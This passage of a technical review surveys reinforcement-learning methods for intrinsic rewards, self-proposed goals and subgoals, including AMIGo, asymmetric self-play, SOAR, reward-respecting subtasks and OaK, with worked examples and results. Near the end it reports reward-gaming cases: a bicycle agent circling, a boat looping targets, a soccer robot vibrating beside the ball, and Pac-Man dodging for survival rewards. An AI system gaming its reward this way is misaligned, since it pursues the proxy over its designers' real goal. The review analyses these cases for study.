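| Visit counts | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ICM | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IMPALA (task reward only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RND, ICM and visit counts are novelty bonuses. RIDE rewards the agent for actions that greatly change its internal representation of the state. Asymmetric self-play also uses a learned proposer.

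On the easier tasks, AMIGo was no better than RND or RIDE. Its average of 0.17 on the hardest maze comes from one successful run out of five. On the middle KeyCorridor, the averages and standard deviations are consistent with about three successful runs out of five for AMIGo and one for RND, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better evidence for AMIGo is that it sometimes solved the two hardest tasks, which no other method did.

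Campero and colleagues searched over about ten of AMIGo's settings but only two for each of the four novelty-style methods, which favored AMIGo. They gave those four methods a different advantage by running them with every combination of full and partial views of the grid and reporting the best result for each task, while AMIGo always had the full view.

### When difficulty was the wrong guide

In ablations, AMIGo did much worse without either of the two extra terms in the teacher's reward. The complete system needed 7 million steps on the easiest KeyCorridor. When the teacher no longer received the task reward, the system needed 240 million steps, and the student earned no reward on the four harder tasks. Without the bonus for changing tiles, it needed 400 million steps, and the student again earned no reward on the four harder tasks. A teacher trained on the bonus alone failed even on the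 medium tasks, so the bonus could not replace the difficulty rule.

The task reward cannot help the teacher until the student first completes the task. Before then, the main link between the teacher's goals and the task is the bonus for changing tiles. The bonus works in MiniGrid because the objects that move are mostly the ones the agent needs. In a house where someone rearranged the ornaments every day, the same bonus would send the student after ornaments. Campero and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may not suit every domain.

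The form of the difficulty reward mattered too. One alternative gave the teacher a reward of *t*/*T* when the student reached the goal in *t* steps, for *t* below the threshold *T*, and a gradually declining reward above it. With *T* = 5, a goal reached in 4 steps would earn the teacher 0.8 instead of a penalty of 0.3. Agents trained this way earned no task reward in any of the six environments. Campero and colleagues observed that teachers with these smoother rewards often settled on goals that earned them less than the maximum and did not help with the task.

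None of the paper's variants has a teacher that picks tiles at random, so it is hard to tell how much of AMIGo's success came from the teacher's choices and how much from giving the student many different goals to practice.

### Alice and Bob

Asymmetric self-play, an earlier method, includes that control. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes a task by doing it. In the "repeat" version, the environment then resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts from that state and has to undo what Alice did. Their rewards depend on the number of steps each takes, *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>, with a scale factor κ:

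$$R_{\text{Bob}} = -\kappa\, t_B, \qquad R_{\text{Alice}} = \kappa \max(0,\ t_B - t_A)$$

If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7κ. Once Bob also takes only 5 steps, Alice earns nothing and has to find another task. If Bob fails, the formula counts all the remaining steps of the episode as his. In an 80-step episode, Alice therefore earns (75 − 5)κ = 70κ for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only (60 − 20)κ = 40κ for a 20-step task that he fails. Alice earns the most from the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

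AMIGo's teacher would lose 0.3 for every such failure. Alice needs no penalty for impossible tasks because she has just carried out each task herself, but this method works only in environments that can reset or where actions are reversible or nearly so.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method, which applies to environments with finitely many states and predictable transitions. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be getting no reward, because Bob could improve on any task where he was slower than her. If Bob did not take the fastest route between some pair of states, Alice could get a reward by setting that route as a task. So Bob must know the fastest route between every pair of states, including any route the end task requires. But most tasks require far less than this, and an agent in a large environment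 is unlikely to come close to learning all of these routes.

Over ten runs in a maze with a light switch, a door switch and a flag to reach, self-play reduced the number of task episodes needed to learn. The benefit was much smaller when Alice acted at random. A random Alice never changed more than one object in an episode, while a trained Alice progressed from changing one object to two and then three. This is good evidence that the learned proposals helped in that maze.

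However, Sukhbaatar and colleagues mostly counted only the episodes spent on the task, leaving out self-play. In one experiment with a simulated swimming worm, 75% of the steps in each training batch came from self-play. Their result is valuable if task rewards are hard to obtain and movement is easy, but it does not show that the agent was more sample-efficient overall.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested directly whether self-play tasks of suitable difficulty are useful. In the real maze task, the light is always off at the start, and the agent has to turn it on before it can see anything else. They kept Alice's reward formula the same but varied how often the light was off at the start of self-play, from 10% to 90% of episodes. If the light usually starts on, Alice learns to turn it off, and in the reverse version Bob gets plenty of practice at turning it back on. If it usually starts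 off, reverse self-play teaches Bob to leave it off or turn it off, the opposite of what the real task requires. Self-play produced large speed-ups when its tasks resembled the real one, and the benefit shrank as the tasks became less similar.

### Learning progress

A goal's difficulty at one moment does not show whether practicing it will help. For example, a door might open at random half the time, whatever the student does. If the attempts that succeed take long enough, AMIGo's teacher earns an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per attempt for proposing that the student open it, although the student has nothing to learn. Rewarding learning progress, the change in success rate on a goal, avoids this problem because the success rate on the door stays at about 50%.

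Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used learning progress to choose what a simulated robot arm should practice. The arm had four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in the air, and stacking two cubes. In about a tenth of its episodes, the agent tested itself without random exploration. If *C*<sub>i</sub>(*n*) is its success rate over the last *l* tests on goal type *i*, then its learning progress and the probability of choosing that type are

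$$LP_i = C_i(n) - C_i(n - l), \qquad P(i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1 - \varepsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where *N* is the number of goal types and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose success at pushing has risen from 30% to 60% and success at placing from 10% to 20%, while reaching has stayed at 95% and stacking at 0%. With ε = 0.4, the agent practices pushing 55% of the time, placing 25%, and the other two 10% each. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a drop in success at reaching would also bring the agent back to practice it. The random share lets the agent notice when stacking becomes learnable.

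To test this, Colas and colleagues added goals that the arm could not achieve, such as pushing cubes that moved randomly out of its reach. With four achievable goal types and seven impossible ones, an agent that chooses at random spends only 4/11 (about 36%) of its practice on goals it can learn. Over ten runs per setting, the advantage of learning progress over random choice grew with the number of impossible types. In another test, they shifted the robot's perception of one cube partway through training. The agent using learning progress took 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for random choice. However, the learning progress measure lags because it is averaged over past tests, so the agent keeps practicing skills it has already mastered.

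Learning progress rules out goals that are impossible, already mastered or governed by luck, but it does not favor goals that help with a particular task. An agent could make excellent progress at stacking cubes when its designer needs it to open a drawer. This is not a flaw in CURIOUS, which had no end task. Colas and colleagues defined the goal types by hand and measured average success across all the achievable goals.

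This is typical of the agents that *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". These agents generate their own goals and learn to achieve them, to build a varied repertoire of skills. The survey distinguishes rewards for competence, which an agent earns by achieving its own goals, from rewards for knowledge, which it earns for surprise, novelty or better predictions.

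### Training the intrinsic reward on the task return

A more direct way to make intrinsic rewards useful is to adjust them according to their effect on the task return. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) does this with a network that assigns an intrinsic reward to each action in each state. The network proposes no explicit goals, but like a goal proposer, it determines what the agent is rewarded for along the way.

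Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η those of the intrinsic reward. Each round has two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{\text{task}+\text{int}}, \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{task}}\, \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

Here *J*<sup>task</sup> is the expected task return, *J*<sup>task+int</sup> also includes the weighted intrinsic reward, and α and β are step sizes. The first update improves the policy on the combined reward. The second calculates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy, and how that would have changed the task return. If a larger intrinsic reward for jumping would have led to a higher game score, the second update increases that reward.

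On 15 Atari games, agents with the learned reward outscored the same algorithm without it on every game, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 of the games, they also outscored agents given a simple bonus for staying alive. These comparisons somewhat favor the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for it per game and reported the best, while the plain agent kept its default settings.

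A second experiment, with no tuning for each domain, used five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. Over ten runs, the learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, the ant. The learned reward also carried a lot of information about the task. Policies trained on it alone did about as well as policies trained on both rewards on three of the robots, better on another and worse on the remaining one.

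This method ties the intrinsic reward to the task more closely than AMIGo does, but it depends more on finding the task reward. If every episode returns zero, the estimated gradient of the task return is zero too, and η doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues chose games on which the plain agent already performed well. Their method can use rewards that are late or infrequent, but it can't search for a reward the agent has never found.

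### Language models as proposers

Language models provide some knowledge of what might be useful before the agent starts training. In *SENSEI* (2025), a model that processes both images and text rates how interesting scenes from the environment are, and the agent learns to predict these ratings itself. Exploration is then guided by a human sense of what is interesting, though an interesting scene may still be irrelevant to a given task.

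Other systems have a language model write practice problems for a second copy of itself, or for itself in another role. Like subgoals, these problems provide rewards the model can earn when the real problems are too hard, although they are not intermediate states in a longer episode. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the standard objective as maximizing the difficulty of the proposed tasks for the current solver, with a filter on which tasks enter training.

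In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for difficulty with a reward for usefulness. They collected competition math problems that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, failed in all of 128 attempts. In their system, SOAR, a teacher copy of the model writes 64 problems with answers, and a student copy trains on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward is the resulting change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never sees. If the average reward has passed a threshold, the improved student becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the student returns to its earlier state.

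For the main control, Sundaram and colleagues trained a teacher by the same procedure but rewarded it for problems of moderate difficulty. In other controls, the student trained only on the hard problems, with either the usual number of attempts per problem or four times as many. All tests used hard problems held back from training. On those from the MATH benchmark, a student trained only on hard problems with the usual number of attempts solved 9.6% when given 32 attempts at each. Training with four times as many attempts raised this by 2.8 percentage points, while adding SOAR's problems to the training raised it by 9.3. The teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty did worse than SOAR on both MATH and a second benchmark, HARP.

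The difficulty reward was also less reliable. Of three teachers trained with it, one produced problems that gave students little or no improvement on any benchmark. The reward also sharply reduced variety. These teachers scored 11 on an estimate of the number of distinct concepts in a set of 128 questions, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for student progress. Yet 55% of their problems had correct answers, compared with 33% of the problems that SOAR selected, so correct answers and moderate difficulty were evidently not enough to ensure that students improved.

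Three teachers are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens, and some teachers rewarded for difficulty taught very well. Problems from the untrained model sometimes worked as well as SOAR's, so training the teacher helped largely by making results more consistent. Measuring usefulness directly takes a lot of compute, because the system has to train several students to score each batch of problems. Longer experiments may reveal further trouble, because *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a degradation that appeared only because its runs were longer than those in earlier work.

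An approach that takes less computation is to show the proposer the problems that matter. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) gave a teacher programming problems that the student had never solved. The teacher wrote an easier variant of each, which entered training only if the student solved it in 30–70% of attempts. It then wrote a harder variant from the easier one alone, with a target solve rate of 10–50%. Over three runs, students solved 11 of 146 previously unsolved problems at least once, though often not at the next check. Students trained directly on the hard problems solved none of them, and neither did a published model trained by unguided self-play. On separate test problems, guided students solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for the unguided model. This comparison is weak because it sets three runs against one, and because Jana and colleagues used the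 test problems to choose the best checkpoint from each of their runs.

A proposer can make problems harder in ways unrelated to the target problem, even when it is given the target. In one of the unsolved problems, a man in iron armor moves up, down, left or right on a grid and gets stuck next to magnets. GASP's teacher wrote an easier variant that asked for the largest connected open area in a maze, which is a sensible first step. Its harder variant added diagonal connections, which the original problem doesn't have, and left out the magnets that made the original hard. GASP measures how often the student solves each variant, but not whether the variant leads toward the original problem.

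## Good and bad subgoals in Pac-Man and a two-room maze

Sundaram and colleagues had to train several students to find out whether one batch of practice problems was useful. In a small enough world, researchers can calculate how much a subgoal helps or harms learning. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, did this for checkpoints on the way to a goal. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a doorway between two rooms. People chose the subgoals in both cases, so the results concern what makes a subgoal good, not how well an agent can find one.

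### Counting rounds of value iteration

Value iteration computes the value of every state for an agent that already knows the rules of its environment. All values start at zero, and each round updates all of them at once:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s, a) + \gamma V_k(s') \right]$$

Zhai and colleagues counted how many rounds it takes before an agent can get from the start to the goal by always taking the action with the highest estimated value. The values don't have to be accurate by then, as long as they lead the agent toward the goal.

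The first example is a 4×4 grid with walls, in which the start is 8 steps from the goal. With a reward of *B* at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the first round gives a value of *B* to the state next to the goal. The second round gives γ*B* to the state two steps away, and so on. The start gets a nonzero value only in the eighth round, and until then every action there has an estimated value of zero.

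Now suppose the agent also earns a reward at each of two checkpoints, which divide the route into two legs of 3 steps and one of 2. The first round gives a value to the state before each checkpoint and the state before the goal. These values spread backward in parallel, and after three rounds each state on the route has a value that comes from the next reward ahead. The goal's reward has not yet affected the value of the start, but the agent can follow the values to the first checkpoint, then to the second, and then to the goal.

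The number of rounds therefore falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest leg. If *D* is the number of steps between two states and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the checkpoints, the requirement changes from

$$k \geq D(\text{start}, \text{goal}) = 8 \quad \text{to} \quad k \geq \max\{D(\text{start}, c_1),\ D(c_1, c_2),\ D(c_2, \text{goal})\} = 3$$

The spacing of the checkpoints matters as much as their number. If both were within the first two steps, the last leg would be 6 steps long and the agent would need six rounds. With two checkpoints on this route, the agent needs at least three rounds wherever they are placed.

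These rounds measure how much computation value iteration needs. Value iteration doesn't explore, so the proof doesn't show whether an agent that has to discover the rewards would also benefit. To test this, Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in a 7×7 maze with a single path, a reward of 10 at the goal and optional rewards of 1 along the way. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with the extra rewards could reach the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 without them. In a maze with keys and locked doors, 90 of 100 agents succeeded after 40 episodes when they earned rewards for keys and doors, compared with 3 of 100 when they didn't. After 160 episodes, 74 of the 100 agents without these rewards succeeded.

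### Checkpoints the agent can visit only once

The proof requires that the agent can visit each checkpoint at most once per episode, whatever it does. A food pellet in Pac-Man meets this condition because no action brings it back once Pac-Man has eaten it, but a square in an ordinary maze does not, because the agent can leave and return.

Designers can often create the condition by changing what the state includes. In the single-path maze, each checkpoint had a marker that disappeared when the agent reached it. The agent could still walk back to the square, but it would be in a different state, with no marker and no reward. In their key tasks, Zhai and colleagues gave the agent no action for dropping a key. The standard DoorKey task has such an action, so the agent can pick up the key more than once.

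Without the condition, a checkpoint can trap the agent. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal gives a reward of 10, and a checkpoint gives 100 each time the agent enters it. The agent can re-enter the checkpoint by bumping into a wall. With γ = 0.9, doing this forever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent never goes on to the goal, no matter how many rounds of value iteration are run.

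The simplest version of the proof also assumes that every route to the goal passes through all the checkpoints in the same order. When both conditions hold, the extra rewards reduce the number of rounds, and the agent still finds the shortest path.

### Rewards for food and for survival

Zhai and colleagues used a small Pac-Man game to show how much the choice of event matters. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets and loses if he is caught by a ghost, which takes the shortest path toward him. Every version of the experiment gave a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing, but the versions differed in the rewards for each pellet eaten and each step survived. The table gives the share of games won after different numbers of Q-learning episodes, averaged over ten training runs with 100 test games each.

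| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

The food reward of 1 made learning faster but did little or nothing for final skill. After 1,000 episodes, the agent with the reward wins most of its games, while the agent without it almost never wins. An experiment that stopped there would not have shown that the agent without it wins nine games in ten only 500 episodes later. By the end, the gap is 2.4 percentage points, and even that may be due to chance, since Zhai and colleagues report no spread across the ten runs.

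Increasing the food reward to 10 made learning faster still but did not improve the final result. This reward is relatively safe because Pac-Man has to eat every pellet to win and can eat each one only once. Every winning game earns the same total for food, apart from discounting, so the reward gives the agent little reason to prefer one way of winning over another.

Pac-Man also has to survive to win, but rewarding survival made the agent perform worse. The agent earns this reward at every step, so, ignoring discounting, staying alive for ten extra steps is worth as much as winning. Zhai and colleagues found that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and that the ghost eventually caught it. The second and fourth versions differ only in the survival reward, so that reward clearly caused the drop from 78.0% to 2.5% after 1,000 episodes.

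The game illustrates the theory but does not test it directly. The proofs assume that each action has a deterministic outcome and that no reward is negative, and the game violates at least the second assumption.

### Faster learning, longer routes

Most tasks allow more than one route to the goal, and the routes may pass through different checkpoints. Zhai and colleagues prove that in such tasks the extra rewards can reduce computation but lead to a longer path.

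If the goal's reward is not too large compared with the reward at each checkpoint, the agent heads for the nearest checkpoint, then for the nearest one it can reach from there, and so on. It cannot circle forever, because it can visit each checkpoint only once and there are finitely many. It eventually comes to a point from which it can reach the goal without passing another checkpoint, and if the goal is close enough, it goes straight there. The number of rounds depends only on the distance to the nearest checkpoint, which may be very short. However, the nearest checkpoint may be on a roundabout route. In one example, the agent takes a longer route to the goal after one or two rounds, and it finds the shortest route only with more rounds and suitable rewards.

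A Q-learning experiment by Zhai and colleagues shows that the size of the rewards matters. The agent could take any of three routes, each blocked by locked doors with matching keys, and earned 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and offered 4 in these extra rewards, while another took 24 steps and offered 12. They trained 100 agents with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and another 100 with a reward of 1,000.

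After 150 episodes, 99 of the 100 agents with a goal reward of 10 reached the goal, as did all 100 with a goal reward of 1,000. Both groups needed well over 20 steps on average at that stage. The average for the larger reward then fell to 13.0 steps after 1,550 episodes and 12.2 after 3,150. With the smaller reward, every agent was taking the 24-step route by the end.

The discount factor, 0.9 in this experiment, explains the difference. At the start of an episode, a goal reward of 10 is worth 3.14 by the 12-step route and 0.89 by the 24-step route. The longer route reduces the goal reward's value by 2.25, but the four additional rewards for keys and doors add more than that. A goal reward of 1,000 is worth 314 by the short route and 89 by the long one, so a few rewards of 2 are too small to make the long route better.

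The longer routes therefore had two causes. With the large goal reward, the agents had found a route that worked but had not finished learning, and more training corrected the problem. With the small goal reward, the long route was the best response to the rewards they received, so more training only made them take it more consistently. A test after 150 episodes could not have distinguished the two cases.

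### A doorway behind a strip of penalties

In the two-room maze of Sutton and colleagues, the agent must pass through a single doorway to get from its starting room to the goal in the other room, so the doorway seems to be an obvious subgoal. But each step in a strip of cells between the start and the doorway has a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.99. The best route goes around the strip and takes 18 steps, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

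Sutton and colleagues compared two options for reaching the doorway. They trained one to get there in as few steps as possible, regardless of the task reward, so it went through the strip. They trained the other on what they call a reward-respecting subtask, in which the agent continues to collect the task reward on the way and receives an additional value that depends on where it stops. The agent learns a policy and a stopping rule that maximize the expected value of

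$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma^{j-1} R_j + \gamma^{K-1} z(S_K)$$

where *R*<sub>j</sub> are the task rewards, *K* is the step at which the option stops, and *z* is the stopping value of the state it stops in.

To define the stopping value, Sutton and colleagues describe each state by a list of numbers called features, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>d</sub>. The estimated value of a state on the main task is a weighted sum of its features, *v̂*(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub>(*s*). The subtask of attaining feature *i* has the stopping value

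$$z^i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w}^i - w_i)\, x_i(s)$$

The bonus weight *w̄*<sup>i</sup> is an optimistic replacement for the current weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, so the agent values the state as usual except that it treats feature *i* as worth a lot. In the maze, each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weight for the doorway to 1, so stopping there is worth 1 and stopping anywhere else is worth that cell's ordinary estimated value.

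The path around the strip reaches the doorway in 12 steps, so the subtask is worth 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895 at the start. Arriving instantly would be worth 1, so a shortcut through the strip could gain at most 0.105, while a single step in the strip reduces the return by nearly 1. The agent therefore learned to go around. Because the task reward still counted, it also learned to finish the task when it was already close to the goal instead of turning back to the doorway.

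### Why only one of the options sped up planning

Sutton and colleagues had the agent wander at random for 50,000 steps to learn a model of each option and each of the four basic moves. A model predicts the total reward the agent will collect and where it will end up. The agent then planned with a form of value iteration that treats an option as one more choice:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o} \left[ r(s, o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, o)\, V(s') \right]$$

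Here *r*(*s*, *o*) is the expected discounted reward while the agent follows option *o* from state *s*, and *p* is the chance that the option ends in state *s′*, discounted for the time it takes.

The goal is 6 steps beyond the doorway, so the correct value of the doorway is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Once the planner has computed this, the reward-respecting option lets it compute the value of the start in a single update: 0.99¹² × 0.951 ≈ 0.843. With only the basic moves, the same information has to pass through 12 updates, one cell at a time. The planner updates cells in random order, so many updates in between accomplish nothing.

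The shortest-path option covers the same distance in one update, but its prediction includes the penalties. From the starting position, the penalty for even one step in the strip cancels out everything the agent can gain by reaching the doorway, so the maximum in the formula excludes the option there. The planner still has to evaluate the option, so each update takes five calculations instead of four. Planning with the shortest-path option took more of these calculations overall than planning with no option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the extra calculation per update or that the option was rarely part of a good route, but they did not separate the two explanations.

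In every case, the planner eventually found the best policy. The useless option wasted time but did no lasting damage, unlike the survival reward in Pac-Man. This is because the bonus for reaching the doorway affected only how the agent learned the option. The planner evaluated each choice by the task reward and could always use basic moves instead.

The comparison leaves out the experience needed to learn the options and their models, and 50,000 steps is a lot for a maze with 72 cells. Sutton and colleagues have in mind a long-lived agent in a world whose layout is mostly stable while the value of different places changes. Such an agent could reuse a model many times. For a single task, the experiment shows that the options reduce planning effort, but not that they improve sample efficiency.

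### How large the bonus should be

A reward-respecting subtask can turn into a shortest-path subtask if its bonus is too large. With a bonus weight of 1, reaching the doorway one step sooner than the 12-step route allows is worth about 0.009. With a weight of 100, it is worth about 0.9, nearly as much as the penalty for a step in the strip. Sutton and colleagues found that an option trained with a weight of 100 took the shortest path and slowed planning in the same way. A weight of 10 produced an intermediate option that still helped. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first and slower later.

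Sutton and colleagues also tested the method in a maze with four rooms, where each move went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. Each method gave the planner four options. Reward-respecting options led to the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options, options derived from the layout of the maze, and options learned by option-critic. Shortest-path options gave the planner an early advantage over basic moves here, so ignoring the task reward on the way to a subgoal is not always harmful. Basic moves alone ended slightly ahead of every set of options. This difference may mean little, because progress was measured by the planner's own estimate of the value of the starting state, and several methods overestimated that value.

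Option-critic's last place is surprising, since it trains its options on the task reward alone. Sutton and colleagues attribute the result partly to the method improving its options mainly in states that the agent visits on its usual route, while the planner needed good predictions everywhere. The method also has no separate stopping value for each option, so the options it learned were rarely distinct.

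Reward-respecting subtasks are less helpful when the task reward is sparse. If the agent has never received any reward, as is typical early in DoorKey, all the task rewards in the formula are zero, and so are the estimated values. Only the discounted bonus remains, and if moves have predictable results, the agent maximizes it by taking the shortest path. The two ways of training an option would give the same result until the agent found a reward or a penalty. The agent would also have no experience on which to base the bonus weight, which Sutton and colleagues define as one of the largest values that *w*<sub>i</sub> takes over time. In the mazes, they chose the weight themselves.

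They do suggest testing whether a feature should get a subtask by checking that its weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is sometimes high and sometimes low. A doorway would pass this test if the goal moved from room to room, because the agent would sometimes have a reason to go through it and sometimes not. If a feature's value never changes, the agent can learn it once and doesn't need to plan for it again.

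### OaK: agents that pose their own subproblems

People had chosen the doorway as a subgoal. Richard Sutton and colleagues ended their paper by proposing that the agent should construct the features itself, and that the results of planning should influence which features it uses. They called this design Oak, short for "options and knowledge". Sutton presented it more fully in a 2025 keynote.

The primary source on OaK is the talk's abstract, in *The OaK Architecture* (2025) from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). An OaK agent repeats five steps. It constructs a new feature, poses a subtask of attaining that feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. Sutton and colleagues had carried out the last four steps one after another in the two-room maze, whereas an OaK agent runs all the steps continually and in parallel.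 The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight in its networks, which determines how quickly that weight changes.

In the talk, Sutton described a way to keep the number of subgoals manageable. The agent ranks its features, poses subtasks only for those near the top, and tracks how useful each feature, option and model has been. It then builds new features from the useful ones. This would tie the choice of subgoals to the task, since the agent would stop posing a doorway as a subgoal if it never improved a plan. It would also reduce the wasted calculations in the two-room maze, where the planner kept evaluating an option it rarely used. But the selection can only be as good as the measure of usefulness, and a subgoal that will matter much later may look useless until then.

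No one appears to have tested the complete architecture. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton told an MIT audience he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still cannot learn continually in a reliable way. They tend to forget old knowledge or lose the ability to learn. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton said that the field had no real examples of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. Khurram Javed, a former student who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, narrowed this to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself, which is the part of OaK that matters most for self-generated subgoals.

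### Recent tests of the separate steps

Other researchers have tested ideas that correspond to some of OaK's steps. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) worked on the choice of features, pointing out that the procedure of Sutton and colleagues takes its features as given and creates an option for each. Their agent starts from images. When it encounters an unusually novel scene, it identifies which parts of the image account for the novelty and learns an option for recreating only those parts. A robot that learned to pick up a cup this way would not need a new skill each time someone rearranged the other objects on the table.

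They tested the agent on KeyCorridor, a taxi task and Montezuma's Revenge, all with sparse rewards. It did better than flat agents and better than an agent that found subgoals in the same way but tried to recreate the whole image. The second comparison isolates the effect of leaving irrelevant details out of a subgoal. Novelty determines which subgoals the agent creates, but the task reward helps determine which it pursues. The agent favors options that have earned reward in the past or that lead to places worth exploring.

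Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, designed their agent for tasks with sparse rewards. Machado was also an author of the paper on reward-respecting subtasks. The new agent, Wayfarer, learns features that change slowly as it moves through a game, which tend to distinguish regions with few connections between them. It learns two options for each feature, one for increasing it and one for decreasing it. If *u*<sub>i</sub> is the feature and *x*<sub>t</sub> is what the agent observes at time *t*, the intrinsic reward for the first option over *n* steps is

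$$r^{i+} = u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t)$$

and the reward for the second is the negative of this. The options ignore the task reward completely, as the shortest-path option did in the two-room maze. A separate network learns from the task reward when to use an option and when to use a basic action, so the agent can disregard options that don't help.

Among agents trained on a single stream of experience, Wayfarer achieved the best results on a set of ten difficult Atari games, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It seemed to rely on options at the edge of the territory it had explored and to switch to basic actions as it gained experience in a region. These results are strong evidence that subgoals chosen without reference to the task can help with exploration. They do not test OaK's planning step, because Wayfarer does not learn a model of what its options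 do.

Two other systems do combine self-generated options with planning. Nayyar and Srivastava (2025), in *Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent that invents options while solving a series of problems and uses them to plan solutions to new ones. They report better sample efficiency than the leading methods they compared it with. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes an agent that learns options and a model of their effects together. When the agent has practiced its existing options for a goal and none succeeds often enough, a language model suggests a condition to achieve first, and the agent learns a new option that starts from that condition. This subgoal is created in response to a failure on the task, but the idea for it comes from the language model's training, whereas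 Sutton intends OaK's subgoals to come from the agent's own experience.

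## Progress rewards that change the goal, and a form that preserves it

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and navigate at the same time, so they gave it an extra reward for moving toward the goal. It learned to ride in circles. Each lap took it closer to the goal and then the same distance away. Because it was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, it could keep collecting rewards without ever reaching the goal.

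Other progress rewards have failed similarly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites a boat-racing agent that earned rewards for hitting targets along the course and circled through the same targets instead of finishing the lap. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. None of these rewards met the once-per-episode condition that Zhai and colleagues placed on checkpoints.

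### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues reduced the problem to three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the agent can stay or try to move on, with each attempt succeeding with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a reward of *M*, and from there it returns to the common state. The run never ends, and the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

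Suppose *M* = 20 and ε = 1/50. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. In general, this policy earns

$$\frac{\varepsilon (M - 1)}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

Now suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and replaces the −1 at the intermediate state with a reward of 1.

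| Policy | True reward per step | Altered reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the altered reward is the worst one under the true reward, where the agent would do better by never leaving the common state. Any reward above about 0.39 at the intermediate state, only 2% of the reward at the goal, has this effect. A reward of 0.3 does not, but if ε were 1/1000, the agent would have to wait so long between visits to the goal that a reward of just over 0.02 would be enough.

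### How small a mistake is enough

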